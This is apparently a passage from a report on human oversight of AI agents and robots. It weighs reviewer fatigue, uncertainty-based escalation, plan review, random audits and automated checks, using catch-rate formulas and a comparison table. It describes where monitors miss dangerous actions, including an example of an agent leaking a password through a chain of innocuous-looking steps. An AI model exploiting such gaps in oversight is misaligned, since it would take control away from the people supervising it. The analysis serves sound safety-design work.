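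Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the target of 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. In a shift with 100 answers, that is about 39 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Sonnet 5. On Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, the reviewer's average catch rate would be about 95% for 39 reviews and 99% for 30. When a model's doubts are a poor guide to its errors, people therefore have to review more answers, which takes time and may also make them less reliable. Still, 76% is a modest accuracy target, and reaching it is little evidence about rare catastrophes.

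A rule that triggers human review when a robot is uncertain can miss confident mistakes. It can also raise needless alarms, as the test with real robot arms suggested. When several pushes would move a block equally well, people choose among them arbitrarily, so a robot that learns from them looks uncertain even though any of its choices would be fine.

Reviewing plans takes fewer decisions than reviewing steps, and some indirect evidence suggests that it directs reviewers' attention to where problems start. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 56 runs, it was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts. A person who checks steps one at a time may see nothing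 wrong with any of them, even if the combination is disastrous. In Turan's example, an agent reads a password, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file.

But a sound plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, and 34 of the faults arose at that stage. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge which safeguards could have reached each fault. It selected human review in 33% of runs and an independent automated judge in 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with those safeguards, so these figures are informed guesses. The runs also show how tasks fail, not how catastrophes happen, because almost none of them changed anything outside the test environment.

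A reviewer also needs the right evidence. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. Showing reviewers the evidence that conflicts with the agent's account would probably help more than showing them more steps.

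Random audits can reveal mistakes that uncertainty-based rules never flag, but they stop few of those mistakes. Suppose a filter lets 100,000 actions run each month and a person checks 1,000 of them at random. Even a perfect auditor would stop at most about 1% of the dangerous actions. If the auditor finds none, the rate could still be about three in 1,000, or 300 dangerous actions a month. Audits are therefore useful for finding common faults in a filter, but planted tests are quicker for finding rare dangers.

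Breaks and rotation make better use of people without reducing the number of reviews. On Turan's curve, one person who reviews 100 actions catches 56% of dangers, while four people who review 25 each catch all of them in the same total reviewing time. One person taking three breaks could do equally well only if each break restored them completely. Breaks helped people in Mackworth's and later experiments, but those used simple watching tasks, so the best schedule for someone approving commands could be different. FALCON can't show which schedule is best, because its simulated experts don't recover until the next session.

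The best direct evidence on catching dangerous commands supports using an automated first check, since Anthropic's check stopped far more of them than its testers did. But having a person review the commands that such a check allows may add little protection, because the testers also approved nearly all the dangerous commands that Anthropic's check had missed.

A second check protects more if it uses different information from the first. Wang and colleagues cite a study of software that approves payments, in which several monitors could be wrong at the same time because they shared a source. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule at the same level of safety. A warehouse supervisor who looks at the aisle itself may also add more protection than one who reads the same sensor report as the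 software.

### When cutting review does more harm

The argument for less review depends on the filter as well as on fatigue. Suppose the software adds one action to the reviewer's queue. Let p be the chance that this action is dangerous and q the average chance for the actions behind it. The reviewer's catch rate is r₁ when the extra action comes up and r₂ by the end of the queue. Reviewing the action catches p × r₁ dangers on average. It also moves every later action back one place, which adds q × (r₁ − r₂) misses in total. If all dangers are equally harmful, the extra review helps when

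p / q > 1 − r₂ / r₁.

With Turan's reviewer, whose catch rate falls from 100% to 20%, the right side is 0.8, so the extra action is worth reviewing only if it is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the others. But real reviewers may tire much less. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements of mammogram reading in which the share of cancers found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 scans. At those rates, the right side is only about 0.15, so even an action much safer than average is worth reviewing.

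A filter that can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones sends both to review at the same rate, so p and q are equal. Reviewing more actions then always catches more dangerous ones, even when the reviewer is tired, as long as they still catch some. A tired reviewer catches a smaller share of the dangerous actions they check, but they have no chance of catching the ones they don't check.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten are dangerous. The table compares Turan's reviewer, who has a capacity of 25, with one whose performance declines as the mammogram readers' did and then stays at 66%.

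| What the person reviews | Dangers caught, steep decline | Dangers caught, mild decline |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 actions chosen at random | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 actions that include 5 of the dangers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 actions that include 9 of the dangers | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Cutting the queue to 100 helps the reviewer who tires quickly if the filter puts more than 42% of the dangers in that queue. The threshold rises to 92% for the reviewer who tires slowly, so the filter that finds 90% falls just short. Similarly, in FALCON's results, splitting the work between the simulated expert and the software did no better than leaving it all to the expert when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy and the software alone had 65% accuracy.

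Turan's own data give some support for escalating nearly everything. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary escalation and 50 to a catastrophic action that runs unchecked. If the reviewer never tires, the policy with the lowest penalty on the 125 actions is to escalate almost all of them, because the filter is too weak to pick out the safe ones. With these penalties, an action is worth escalating if its chance of being catastrophic is above 2%. If a tired reviewer catches only 20% of catastrophic actions, escalation is still worthwhile above a 10% chance, ignoring the effect on later reviews. If the penalty for a catastrophe is 5,000 instead of 50, that 10% threshold falls to 0.1%.

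High stakes alone don't show that more review is safer, since the dangers a tired reviewer misses do as much harm as those the filter misses. But when the stakes are high, saving time is a poor reason to skip reviews. A company can let a mediocre filter skip most reviews if people can undo the mistakes later. When mistakes can't be undone, the company should cut review only after measuring how many dangers the filter finds and how steeply its reviewers' catch rate falls as their workload grows.

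Gaps in automatic checks matter most for robots that keep learning. In their review of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check of whether a grasp succeeded can miss what its sensors don't register. Training can then reinforce the faulty action, and the robot repeats it on real objects. Until someone has tested such a check on the dangers that matter, leaving people out of the review because they are tired will probably remove more protection than it saves.

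Neither policy is good enough when the filter is weak and the reviewer tires quickly. In the example with 1,000 actions, reviewing everything catches 2.4 of the ten dangers and reviewing a random tenth catches fewer than one. The company could divide the work among 40 fresh reviewers, who would catch all ten under Turan's optimistic assumptions. If it can't find that many reviewers, it can slow the system down or prevent it from doing anything irreversible.
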